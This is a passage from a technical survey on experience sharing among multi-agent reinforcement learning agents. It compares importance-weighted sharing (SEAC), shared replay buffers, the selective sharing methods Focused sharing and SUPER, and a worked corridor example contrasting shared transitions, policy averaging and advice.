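
With $\lambda = 1$, the sender's left turn in the example above has 0.125 times the weight of one of the receiver's own transitions. The weight is smallest for actions the receiver would almost never take. If the receiver's probability of turning left were 0.001, the weight would fall to 0.00125.

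Sharing still helps when correct weighting makes each update tiny. A receiver exploring alone from that state would take the action once in 1,000 visits and then make one full-sized update. The sender takes it 800 times in 1,000 visits, and the receiver makes a tiny update each time. The average change to the policy is the same in both cases, but it varies less with the shared data. Correctly weighted transitions therefore speed up learning mostly by adding data and reducing the role of luck, whereas copying a policy would make the receiver adopt the sender's behaviour at once.

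### How SEAC performed

The experiments covered ten tasks in four environments where rewards are rare. In the first, three predators received a reward only if at least two of them reached the prey together. In the second, three marines fought an equal team in the video game StarCraft and found out only at the end whether they had won. The others were the food-collecting game and the warehouse, where robots received a reward of 1 for each requested shelf they delivered.

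Christianos and colleagues compared SEAC with separate actor-critic learners and with a single network that all the agents used and trained. They ran each method with five random seeds. The table gives the average return in evaluation episodes after training. The foraging figures are the fraction of food collected, and the warehouse figures are deliveries in 500 steps.

| Task in the tests by Christianos and colleagues | Separate learners | One network | SEAC |
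|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| StarCraft battle | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Foraging, 15-by-15 grid, 3 agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Foraging, 8-by-8 grid, all must cooperate | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Warehouse, 10 by 11, 4 robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 |
| Warehouse, 10 by 20, 4 robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 |

On the hardest warehouse task, SEAC's final training returns were about 70% higher than those of separate learners and 160% higher than those of the single network. In the warehouse, its returns also began to rise after roughly $1/N$ as many steps as the separate learners needed, where $N$ is the number of agents. This is about the speedup expected if each agent simply learned from $N$ times as much data.

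SEAC's advantage depended on rewards being rare. On the easiest foraging task, the three methods did not differ significantly. SEAC scored higher in StarCraft, but its marines learned to run away instead of winning. Three algorithms that train agents with centralised information (QMIX, MADDPG and ROMA) learned nothing on most tasks. The exceptions were MADDPG, which matched SEAC on predators and prey, and QMIX, which did about as well as SEAC on cooperative foraging.

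The single network also trained on every agent's data, so extra data alone can't account for SEAC's higher final returns. Christianos and colleagues suggest that one network forces the agents to behave too similarly to coordinate well. But when agents learn separately without sharing, one often gets ahead of the rest. In the warehouse, a robot that learns early can make all the deliveries, leaving the others with no rewards to learn from. SEAC's agents improved at similar rates but could still develop different policies. By contrast, sharing helped Tan's hunters learn faster but didn't improve their final performance.

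Most of the importance weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents' policies were similar and the weights added little noise. The experiments therefore hardly tested SEAC on agents whose policies differ greatly.

SEAC added 2.8% to the running time on average over the ten tasks, and at most 3.9%. These figures are for processor time on a single machine, where running the simulator often takes longer than training, and they do not include the time spent sending data between machines.

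The Q-learning version, Shared Experience Q-Learning, does not use importance weights. Each agent has a replay buffer, and every batch contains an equal number of transitions from each buffer. With four agents, a batch of 32 has 8 of the learner's own transitions and 24 from the others.

Christianos and colleagues tested it on one warehouse and one foraging task. In the warehouse, sharing made results more consistent between runs but did not significantly raise the average return. In foraging, it significantly raised the average return, and the best evaluation was better than SEAC's. However, results varied much more between runs than for the actor-critic methods.

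Shared Experience Q-Learning used the same number of transitions per update as separate Q-learners, whereas SEAC used more than separate actor-critic learners. The weaker result for Shared Experience Q-Learning could therefore come partly from the lack of extra data per update, and not only from Q-learning itself.

### What the weight does not correct

An importance weight corrects for the sender's choice of action in a state but not for how often the sender visits that state. Suppose a corridor forks, and the sender turns left 90% of the time and the receiver 10%. If both agents behave identically beyond the fork, all the weights there are 1, but the rooms on the left appear nine times as often in the sender's data as they would in the receiver's.

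Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, show that the correct policy gradient needs two ratios:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{\mu}(s)}\;\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\;Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The average is over data from the sender's policy $\mu$, and $d^{\pi}(s)$ and $d^{\mu}(s)$ measure how often each policy visits state $s$. SEAC uses only the second ratio. It omits $d^{\pi}(s)/d^{\mu}(s)$, which is $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11, in the left-hand rooms.

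The receiver could instead multiply the action weights along the whole path to a state, but the noise grows exponentially with the length of the path. If the sender picks between two actions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the receiver picks each with probability 0.5, the average squared weight is 1.04 after one step but about 59 after a hundred steps.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the ratio of state frequencies directly from the data and used it as an extra correction. They trained policies on fixed sets of records from a pole-balancing task and a simulator of HIV treatment. The corrected policies performed substantially better than those trained with action weights alone, and better than the policy that had collected the data. SEAC probably doesn't need this correction because its agents behave alike and so visit similar states.

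The weight also does not account for changes in other agents' behaviour. Another agent's records go out of date just as the receiver's own do, and they may have been collected with different partners.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two remedies for stale data. Both concern an agent's own replay buffer, but they apply equally to shared data. In the first, each record includes the probability that the other agents had of taking the actions they took. When the learner replays the record, it multiplies the loss by

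$$\frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}$$

where $-i$ stands for all the agents other than $i$. In the earlier game of rock-paper-scissors, if A played rock 90% of the time then and 10% now, B's old win with paper counts for only 0.11. Old data thus tend to fade out as the other agents change.

This weight can become large because it is a product over all the other agents. If three partners are each twice as likely to take their recorded actions now as when the experience was collected, their product is 8. The weight is exact only if every agent sees the full state. The learner also needs the other agents' current policies to compute the numerator, so agents that correct shared experience this way have to share policies too.

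The second remedy is to label each record with a fingerprint, a few numbers that indicate when in training the record was made. The Q-network takes the fingerprint as an extra input, so it can learn one value for playing paper early in training and another for playing it later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the training iteration, the exploration rate and the version of the policy as possible fingerprints. Weng and Lee gave their 900 agents fingerprints of this kind as extra inputs. Both of Foerster and colleagues' methods made replay work for independent learners that each controlled one unit in StarCraft battles.

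Agents can also reduce the influence of misleading failures without any information about their partners. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Amato describes, uses a smaller learning rate when the TD error is negative. With rates of 0.1 and 0.01, a TD error of +1 raises a Q-value by 0.1 and an error of −1 lowers it by only 0.01. A failure caused by a partner that was still unskilled therefore has little effect on the Q-value. But if the environment itself is random, the agent will overrate risky actions.

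### A replay buffer shared by concurrent learners

SEAC uses each transition once, soon after it is collected. Schmitt and colleagues studied the harder case in which several agents add to and sample from one large replay buffer. Their agents came from a hyperparameter sweep, a set of training runs that differ in settings such as the learning rate, and trained at the same time on separate copies of the same task. Normally, researchers keep the best run and throw away the data from the rest.

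Schmitt and colleagues started with V-trace, a method that limits noise by clipping importance weights, usually at 1. Clipping introduces an error, because the critic no longer estimates the value of the receiver's policy. It estimates the value of a policy somewhere between the receiver's and the sender's:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\min[\mu(a \mid s),\, \pi(a \mid s)]}{\sum_b \min[\mu(b \mid s),\, \pi(b \mid s)]}$$

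In the example with left and right, the two minima are 0.1 and 0.2, so $\tilde\pi$ goes left a third of the time. Even with more data, V-trace would value the state at 0.33, although its true value under the receiver's policy is 0.1.

They combined two remedies. The first was to include some of the agent's own fresh data in every batch. One new transition for every seven replayed ones was enough for stable learning, whereas training only on replayed data performed significantly worse. The second was a trust region, which rejects a transition if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\tilde\pi$ and the receiver's policy in that state is too large. In the example, this divergence is about 0.15. The test uses the whole policy in that state, not the action taken, because rejecting particular actions would add another bias.

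On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, sharing a buffer helped only with the trust region. Without it, ten agents that shared a buffer did worse than agents with no replay. With it, agents that shared a buffer reached a median score of 97.2% of human performance, compared with 95.4% for agents with separate buffers. The shared buffer also needed a tenth of the memory.

The gain was larger on 57 Atari games with nine agents per game. After 50 million steps per agent, the best agents' median score was 370% of human performance with a shared buffer and 233% with separate ones. However, a single agent with well-chosen settings reached 431% after 200 million steps, while the nine sharing agents needed 60 million steps each, or 540 million in total, to reach 423%. Sharing saved time and made good use of a sweep that would have been run anyway, but it did not reduce the total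 data needed.

### Policies that have no probabilities

Importance weights are unavailable for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. Such policies are common in robot control, where actions are continuous quantities such as the force at each joint. *Safe and Robust Experience Sharing for Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Saglam, Cicek and colleagues, 2022) replaces importance weights with a measure of similarity between policies.

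The receiver takes a batch of the other agents' transitions and computes the action it would have chosen in each state. It subtracts these actions from the recorded ones and calculates the spread of the differences. If both agents had the same policy, the differences would be only exploration noise. The receiver expresses how far the spread departs from that of pure noise as a number $\rho$ and weights the other agents' transitions by $e^{-\rho}$. The weight is 0.90 at $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.61 at $\rho = 0.5$.

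Saglam and colleagues tested this method, DASE, on simulated control tasks, with each agent in its own copy of the environment. The table gives the average return over ten runs with a shared buffer that holds up to 100,000 transitions.

| Method in the tests by Saglam and colleagues | Ant | HalfCheetah | Lunar lander | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no correction | 818 | 8,329 | −8 | 66 |
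| Two agents, similarity weight | 5,123 | 12,375 | 284 | 144 |
| Ten agents, similarity weight | 5,877 | 13,625 | 327 | 165 |

The uncorrected agents probably drew about half their data from their own experience. That share was enough to close the gap in the Atari experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues but not here, which suggests that the safe proportion depends on the task and the algorithm. With continuous actions, there are always untried actions near the recorded ones, so the critic has more opportunities to misestimate their values.

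The similarity weight is crude because one number applies to the whole batch. Even if only a few transitions come from an agent much like the receiver, all of them are discounted equally. Training two agents also took 2.7 times as long as training one when they ran as separate processes and 4.9 times as long when they ran as threads. Saglam and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulator.

### Large simulations and language models

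Recent work has applied the same corrections on a larger scale. *SAPG* (2024) splits as many as 24,576 simulated environments between one leader and several followers, which learn to manipulate objects. Each follower trains on its own data, while the leader also trains on the followers' data, using importance weights. The benefit depends on the followers exploring differently from the leader, but not too differently. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that SAPG does not control this difference, so followers may drift far from the leader.

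Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also share experience. A model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and the update makes the better answers more likely. Each answer is an episode, and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. In *Sharing is Caring* (2025), a group of models trained on a mixture of their own answers and those of others. The total reward was 1,093 when each model used four of its own answers and four from others, 946 with two of its own and six from others, and 854 with six of its own and two from others. The paper's explanation is that strong models do worse when they rely too much on weaker ones, and the shared pool gets worse when every model takes more from it than it contributes.

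Importance weights are unstable here because answers are long. If the receiver gives each token of a 700-token answer a probability just 1% lower than the sender did, the weight for the whole answer is $0.99^{700}$, or about 0.0009. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the average ratio per token, here 0.99, which keeps the weights in a usable range but makes the correction inexact. The method also gives less weight to senders whose answers the receiver would be unlikely to write.

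*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of sharing between two small models learning to solve mathematics problems, one of them specialised in mathematics. When each model trained on all of the other's answers, the stronger model sometimes benefited, but the weaker one did worse and average accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise from the importance weights, which grows with the average squared weight, as in the example with left and right.

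When the models shared only the rewards of their answers, each could evaluate its own answers relative to both models' results. Training stayed stable, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of separate training for most of the run.

The best method sent much less. When one model failed every attempt at a problem and the other solved it, the first model trained directly on one correct solution. This update raises the solution's probability without an importance weight, so it is closer to learning from a demonstration than to the weighted updates in SEAC. It can therefore teach an answer that the receiver would almost never have found, which is when an importance weight is smallest. The method performed as well as or better than separate training at almost every checkpoint, and it added less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a model's answers. Each curve in this comparison comes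 from a single training run, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

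## Choosing which experiences to send

Liu and colleagues' language models learned best when one sent the other a single correct solution instead of every answer it had written. Similarly, Q-learning agents that share transitions at random, or share all of them, often learn no faster than agents that share nothing.

Souza and colleagues tested pairs of DQN agents that each balanced a pole on its own cart and exchanged random transitions after every episode. The agents needed 318 episodes on average to master the task, the same as a DQN agent learning alone.

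### Requesting what is missing

After each episode in this experiment, every agent posted a request on a public board. The other agents each answered by putting up to 128 transitions in the requester's inbox, and the requester added them to its replay buffer before its next episode.

Souza and colleagues compared four ways to choose the transitions. In random sharing, the request is blank and the sender draws from its buffer at random. In prioritised sharing, the request is also blank, but the sender is more likely to draw transitions that had a large TD error when it last used them. In Focused sharing, the request lists the situations that the receiver has rarely experienced, and the sender draws at random from its transitions in those situations. The fourth method uses the same request as Focused sharing, but the sender draws from the requested transitions by priority, as in prioritised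 sharing.

To make a Focused request, the receiver divides each of the four state variables (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and velocity) into bins. Each combination of bins and action is a grid cell. The receiver counts the transitions in its buffer that fall in each cell and requests transitions for every cell that has ten or fewer.

An agent earned a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stayed up, up to a maximum of 200. It completed the task when it had scored at least 199 in ten consecutive episodes. Agents that had not done so after 1,000 episodes counted as failures, with a result of 1,000. The table shows 100 results for each method, from either 100 lone agents or 50 pairs.

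| Method in the tests by Souza and colleagues | Mean episodes to completion | Standard deviation | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, uniform replay | 318 | 177 | 0 |
| Random sharing, uniform replay | 318 | 163 | 0 |
| Focused sharing, uniform replay | 154 | 112 | 0 |
| Alone, prioritised replay | 300 | 246 | 0 |
| Prioritised sharing, prioritised replay | 460 | 371 | 26 |
| Focused and prioritised sharing, prioritised replay | 207 | 215 | 5 |

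Focused sharing halved the number of episodes. Much of the gain came late in training, when the other agents took a long time to improve from a score of about 175 to 200. Agents with Focused sharing made this improvement sooner.

Prioritised sharing was worse than no sharing only because some agents failed to finish. The 74 that did finish averaged about 270 episodes, fewer than the lone agents needed. Souza and colleagues suspect the problem was that prioritised replay gives newly arrived transitions the highest priority. A regular supply of them then keeps the agent from replaying its older transitions, which the buffer eventually discards before the agent has learned enough from them.

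Repetition may have made this worse. Prioritised sharing allows a sender to send the same high-error transition after several episodes, or to return one it got from the receiver. Focused sharing limits such repeats, because the receiver stops requesting transitions from a cell once it has enough.

The grid works only if both agents describe states and actions in the same way and the state has few variables. With ten bins per variable and two actions, the pole-balancing task has 20,000 cells. A robot with 20 variables would have $2 \times 10^{20}$ cells, nearly all of them empty. A cell may also be empty for a good reason, such as being in a dead end of a maze.

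### Sending the most surprising transitions

*Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2024) introduces SUPER, a method in which the sender chooses what to share. It adds one step to ordinary DQN training. After collecting new transitions, each agent sends those with the largest TD errors to all the other agents, which add them directly to their replay buffers. SUPER requires all agents to have the same observation and action spaces, and an environment that responds to them all in the same way.

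The user sets a target $\beta$, the fraction of its transitions that each agent should send. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested three rules for meeting it. The quantile rule sends a transition if its absolute TD error is among the top $\beta$ of the agent's most recent errors:

$$|\delta_t| \ge \text{the } (\beta k)\text{-th largest of the last } k \text{ absolute TD errors}$$

With the default $k = 1{,}500$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the error must be at least as large as the 150th largest recent error. The Gaussian rule keeps only the mean and variance of the recent errors and sets the cutoff as if the errors were normally distributed. This saves memory and may send a whole cluster of unusual transitions when the quantile rule would send only part of it. The stochastic rule sends each transition with a probability that rises with its TD error, as in prioritised replay.

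The quantile and Gaussian rules performed about equally well, while the stochastic rule did about as well or worse. In ordinary prioritised replay, random choice usually works better than always taking the transitions with the largest error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that SUPER differs because a sender considers each transition only once. If the stochastic rule skips a valuable transition, the other agents never see it. Receivers also sampled at random from their own buffers, so a transition had to be picked in two random draws before another agent could learn from it.

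At low targets, the Gaussian rule sent far more experiences than intended and never went much below 1%. This is probably because TD errors have a longer tail than a normal distribution. If they followed an exponential distribution, for example, the rule would send about 10% at a 10% target, but about 0.9% at a 0.01% target.

### How SUPER performed

In Pursuit, eight agents hunt 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16-by-16 grid, and at least two agents must surround an evader to catch it. In Battle, two teams of six fight each other. In Adversarial Pursuit, eight prey try to avoid four predators and lose reward whenever a predator tags them. In the last two tasks, the opposing team had trained beforehand and no longer learned. The table compares the learning team's total reward under the quantile rule at $\beta = 0.1$, with separate DQN learners, and with a single network for all agents.

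| Task in the tests by Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Training steps | Separate learners | SUPER | One network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 800,000 | 181.4 | 454.5 | −139.0 |
| Battle | 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 | |
| Battle | 300,000 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Adversarial Pursuit | 300,000 | −719.8 | −506.3 | −268.8 |

SUPER more than doubled the reward in Pursuit. In Battle, its lead shrank from 24.5 points to 7.6 as training went on, so a large part of the benefit there was faster learning.

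SUPER outperformed the single network in Pursuit, roughly matched it in Battle and did clearly worse in Adversarial Pursuit. Pursuers must approach an evader from different sides, and a single network makes it harder for them to take different roles. Prey that only have to run away can probably all behave alike, in which case sharing a network does little harm and lets it learn from every agent's data.

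SUPER also beat separate learners in three games from the Melting Pot collection and in a two-player version of Space Invaders. Its advantage held for different learning rates and exploration settings, and when the opposing teams learned at the same time.

In Pursuit, SEAC did much worse than even the separate DQN learners at 800,000 steps and caught up only after about 8 million. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of sharing, because SEAC uses each transition once, while a DQN agent replays its transitions many times.

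Two further tests are more informative because they changed only the choice of transitions. In one, agents shared every transition, which amounts to separate networks with a common replay buffer. In the other, they shared a small fraction chosen at random. Both methods did significantly worse than SUPER in Pursuit and Battle, and neither was much better than no sharing. The results in Adversarial Pursuit depended more on when in training the researchers measured them.

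Gerstgrasser and colleagues also varied the target share of transitions to send in Pursuit from 0.01% to 100%. After one to two million steps, SUPER performed best with a target between 1% and 10%. Sharing everything performed slightly worse than sharing nothing. Early in training, even very low targets brought a significant gain.

At the best target sharing rates, each agent's buffer still holds mostly its own data. If eight pursuers each send 10% of their transitions, a buffer receives 0.7 transitions from other agents for every one its owner collects, so 59% of its contents are the owner's. The owner's share is 93% if they send 1% and 12.5% if they send everything. The selection of transitions must matter as well as this mixture, because random transitions sent in small numbers brought no comparable gain.

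### Conflicting results on Q-learning

Christianos and colleagues found that Shared Experience Q-Learning raised the average return in the foraging game, though it helped less than SEAC did, and much less than SUPER helped in Pursuit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast with their own results when they write that Christianos and colleagues saw no improvement when DQN agents shared experience.

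Gerstgrasser and colleagues' explanation is that Christianos and colleagues shared experiences without selecting them. The SUPER experiments in Pursuit and Battle support this, since sharing everything brought little or no benefit there either. But the two studies differ in other ways. With four agents, 75% of every batch in Shared Experience Q-Learning came from other agents, and SUPER's learners also used prioritised replay. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not run SUPER on the warehouse or foraging tasks, which would have been the most direct test.

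Sharing all experiences sometimes works. In *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, Dahal and Vaezi (2025) simulated two neighbouring mobile-phone base stations with three users each. Each station had its own DQN agent, which adjusted the power and direction of the station's signals. A strong signal from one station interferes with reception in the other's cell.

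A station sent a transition to its neighbour only if one of its users received interference from the neighbour's cell above −110 dBm, roughly the level of background noise. The station could work this out from its users' reports of signal quality, and about 75% of the time it sent nothing. The stations still reached 98% of the spectral efficiency (the data rate for a given amount of radio bandwidth) of stations that shared everything, while stations that shared nothing performed poorly.

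Here, selection reduced communication, but agents learned slightly better when they shared everything. The small number of agents may explain the difference from Pursuit. When two agents share everything, each still collects half of its data itself, compared with an eighth when there are eight agents. The selection rule also used a physical measurement that, unlike a TD error, stays meaningful however poorly trained the sender is.

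### Why too much foreign data hurts

The passive agents in Ostrovski and colleagues' study misjudged actions that were rare in their data. They did better relative to their active partners when those partners took more random actions, which provided more data on what happens when an agent does something it thinks is wrong. This suggests that senders should not send only successes, since a receiver also needs evidence about bad actions that it may overrate.

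Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, studied groups of ten agents with separate networks and a shared buffer. Only one agent played in each episode, so each collected about a tenth of the data, but every agent trained on all of it. They compared these agents with a single agent that had collected the same total amount of data itself.

On average, the individual members did worse than the lone agent in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks. Letting the ten members vote on each action, or averaging their actions in the robot tasks, often made up for the loss. Lin and colleagues point out that earlier studies often reported only the combined group's performance, which hid the problem.

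To find the cause, they trained pairs of agents on identical batches from one buffer. One agent played 90% of the episodes and the other played 10%. The 10% agent fell behind its partner by about as much as the group members had fallen behind the lone agent. Since the batches were identical, the gap must have come from how much of the data each agent had produced.

Independent learners may still do better with sharing. Lin and colleagues kept the total amount of data constant, but without sharing, an agent in a group of ten has only a tenth as much data to learn from. Their result shows that an agent learns less from another agent's transition than from one of its own. Sharing helps if the additional data make up for this. That is most likely when rewards are rare, because an agent may otherwise have no successful transitions.

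Lin and colleagues tried several remedies. A larger buffer narrowed the gap in two robot tasks but mostly not in the four Atari games they tested. Smaller groups and partly shared networks improved the individual members but made voting less useful, because the members became more alike. The most promising remedy trained extra outputs in each network to predict the other members' Q-values, which improved the members and kept the benefit of combining them. Independent learners could not do this by sharing only transitions, because the training targets come from the other members' networks.

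### How many agents should share

With more senders, each receiver gets more experience, but its own data makes up a smaller share of the total. Souza and colleagues repeated the Focused sharing experiment with one to ten agents. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the number of episodes an agent needed.

| Agents in the tests by Souza and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
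|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 254 | 111 | 105 | 99 | 112 | 108 | 108 | 110 | 114 | 123 |
| Upper quartile | 403 | 146 | 149 | 122 | 133 | 128 | 130 | 138 | 139 | 158 |

Adding a second agent brought by far the largest gain. Performance peaked at four agents, and ten agents did worse than two. Souza and colleagues capped the number of transitions from each sender but not the total each agent received. With ten agents, a receiver could get up to 1,152 transitions after an episode in which it had collected at most 200 of its own.

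Based on the medians, two agents needed about 222 episodes in total, slightly fewer than one agent alone, and four agents needed about 396. In this task, adding more than one partner saved a little time but used considerably more data.

The harm from large groups depends partly on who shares with whom. Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022), in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, gave ten DQN agents separate copies of a game in which a player combines elements, such as earth and water, to create new ones. The reward grows with each further level of creation. At the end of each episode, an agent had a set probability of sending randomly chosen transitions to its neighbours in a network.

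The researchers compared several networks. In a fully connected group, every agent was a neighbour of every other. In a ring, each agent had two neighbours. In a dynamic network, the agents formed pairs and occasionally visited other pairs for a while. The networks performed very differently on the two tasks that had misleading rewards:

- In the first task, two paths offered growing rewards, but the best solution required the player to leave both halfway and combine their products. At least one agent found this solution in 65% of trials with the dynamic network, 20% with the ring and none with the fully connected group. The dynamic network's lead over agents that did not share was not statistically significant.
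- In the second task, only one of ten paths led to the best reward. The dynamic network succeeded significantly more often than every other method, including no sharing.

On an easier task with a single path, sharing brought no significant benefit. Nisioti and colleagues measured the variety of transitions in the agents' buffers to find out why. Agents in the fully connected group had the most varied individual buffers there, but the group's combined data was the least varied because its members held much the same transitions. They also changed their behaviour most often. Nisioti and colleagues think this instability cancelled out the benefit of more varied experience.

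Adding agents made fully connected groups perform worse and partially connected groups perform better. A large group may therefore still be useful if each agent receives experiences from only a few others at a time, so that some agents can keep pursuing a different approach while the rest settle on one.

### The sender's surprise or the receiver's need

SUPER assumes that what surprises the sender will also be useful to the receiver. This can fail even for a single agent, because TD errors can come from chance as well as ignorance. Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 1 or −1, each half the time. An agent that has correctly learned that its value is 0 will still have an absolute TD error of 1 on every attempt. If another action always brings 0.5 and the agent values it at 0.3, the error is only 0.2. A sender that picks the larger error would send the experience with the random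 reward, from which nobody can learn anything more. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) makes this objection to ordinary prioritised replay and proposes measuring the agent's uncertainty more directly.

Drone simulations by Huang and colleagues suggest that TD error is a useful but incomplete guide. With the same amount of experience, prioritised replay led to two to five times as many successful wildfire missions as uniform replay, and it also improved the search for chemical leaks. But transitions with large errors were not always useful. The researchers later identified the transitions that mattered most for the task, such as near-successes, and measured how heavily these featured among the high-error transitions. This measure had a rank correlation with the success rate of 0.70 in the wildfire task and 0.37 in the search for leaks.

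When agents share experiences, the sender may misjudge what is useful to the receiver because the two know different things. Suppose the sender reaches a goal worth 1 for the first time, having valued the last move at 0. Its TD error is 1, so it sends the transition. If the receiver already values that move at 1, its own TD error is 0 and it learns nothing from the transition. Conversely, an expert that has visited the goal a thousand times has a TD error near 0 there, so it may never send that transition to a novice that has yet to find the goal. Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge that the sender's error is only a stand-in for the receiver's. They expect it to work when the agents are alike and to fail when they are very different.

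Nisioti and colleagues found that even similar agents did worse in every network that shared when they used prioritised replay and were more likely to send high-priority transitions. Agents that did not share were unaffected. They suggest that the receiver could avoid this problem by recomputing each priority from its own Q-values.

*Samples Sharing and Prioritization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lahire, 2024) goes further and leaves the whole choice to the receiver. For each update, each of the eight agents in Pursuit draws 32 transitions at random from its buffer. The receiver computes its own current TD error for all 256 and picks 32 to train on, favouring those with the largest errors, so the senders' TD errors don't affect the choice.

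Over ten runs of 800,000 steps, this method beat separate DQN learners, a single network, and separate networks with a common buffer by a wide margin. Lahire presents these as first results from work in progress. The experiments did not include SUPER, so they do not show which agent should choose the experiences. Each receiver must also take in 224 foreign transitions per update, although it trains on at most 32.

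Receivers can judge transitions this way only after getting them, but with a request like the one in Focused sharing, the sender knows in advance what to look for. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines the receiver's expected surprise with the difference between the two agents' uncertainty. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that a sender could learn to predict each receiver's TD errors and so avoid sending unwanted transitions. They expect this to be difficult because those errors change whenever the receiver learns.

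## What each message teaches and what it costs to send

Selecting transitions reduces how much data agents send when they share experience, but sending a policy or advice might still work better. A small corridor shows what a receiver can learn from each kind of message. The corridor has seven states, numbered 0 to 6, and an agent can move left or right. Entering state 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Agents A and B each have their own copy of the corridor. A has walked only from state 0 to state 3, and B only from state 3 to state 6. Their Q-values started at zero, and they can use a learning rate of 1 because the corridor is deterministic.

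### One corridor, three messages

B has replayed its three transitions and correctly values moving right at 1 in state 5, 0.9 in state 4 and 0.81 in state 3. A's transitions contain no reward, so its Q-values are all still zero.

If B sends its transitions, A can replay them together with its own. The reward then spreads back through all six states, and A's values for moving right become 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 and 0.590, from state 5 back to state 0. A can now follow a route that neither agent has completed. The two halves join at state 3 because the update for A's step from 2 to 3 uses the current value of state 3, whichever agent's data produced it. REINFORCE could not join them, because it learns from the returns of complete episodes and A has never reached a reward.

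A needs only six updates if it starts with the transition nearest the goal, but 36 if it replays the steps in walking order.

If the agents average their Q-tables instead, A's values become 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405 for states 5, 4 and 3, and stay at zero for the rest. A can then replay its own transitions to extend the values back to state 0, but every value will be half the correct size. Averaging also halves B's values until B replays its own data.

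B's advice can help only once A reaches state 3, because B knows nothing about the states before it. Until then, A moves at random. If moving left in state 0 leaves A where it is, A takes 12 steps on average to get from state 0 to state 3. B then has to send "right" before each of A's next three moves. A reaches the goal after 15 steps on average, compared with 42 without advice.

| A's value for moving right in state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
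|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's transitions, replayed with A's own | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average of the two tables | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Average, then replay of A's own transitions | 0.295 | 0.328 | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Advice on three steps, one update per step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The advised steps also go into A's replay buffer, so A can replay them later and learn the same values as it would from B's transitions. But A has to reach state 3 first, and B has to be available when it does. With experience sharing, A could have learned the whole route without leaving state 0.

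Policy sharing does better if A copies B's table instead of averaging. A then has the correct values for states 3 to 5 and can work out the others by replay. Copying is safe here only because A's table contains nothing worth keeping. Repeated averaging also works eventually. If B restores its own values between exchanges, A's values reach 75% of the correct size after two rounds and 99% after seven.

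If A shares with B instead, B would learn nothing from A's table, which is all zeros. A's transitions, however, would give B the correct values for three states B has never visited. Experience can be useful to another agent even if it never led the sender to a reward.

Woo and colleagues tested a larger version of the averaging problem. Their task had two states and 20 actions, and each of 20 agents always took a single action, different from the others. Each agent therefore had data for only two of the 40 Q-values, and every average combined one informed estimate with 19 uninformed ones. Averaging with equal weights eventually converged, but much more slowly than weighting each agent's estimate in proportion to $(1-\alpha)^{-n}$, where $n$ is the agent's number of visits to that entry since the last exchange. At $\alpha = 0.5$, if B has visited an entry three times and A has not visited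 it, the weights are 8 to 1, so B's estimate counts for 89%. The agents must send their visit counts along with their tables, which doubles the communication.

### When the sender is wrong or the task is different

Suppose B acts badly but reports truthfully. In state 4, it correctly values moving right at 0.9 but wrongly values moving left at 0.95, perhaps because that value started too high and B has never corrected it. If A averages its own zero values with B's, it gets 0.475 for left and 0.45 for right, so it turns back at state 4. Advice also turns A back, because B recommends right in state 3 and left in state 4. A then moves back and forth between the two states until the advice budget runs out or A explores for itself.

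B's transitions don't pass this error on to A. If B sends its record of moving left from state 4 along with the other three, A values that move at $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, correctly below the 0.9 for moving right, so even B's mistake is useful to A. But B must have reached state 6 at least once for A to learn where the reward is, so A can still learn little from a bad enough sender. A sender that falsified its records would also do harm, because A would treat a false reward as real and replay would spread it to every state leading there.

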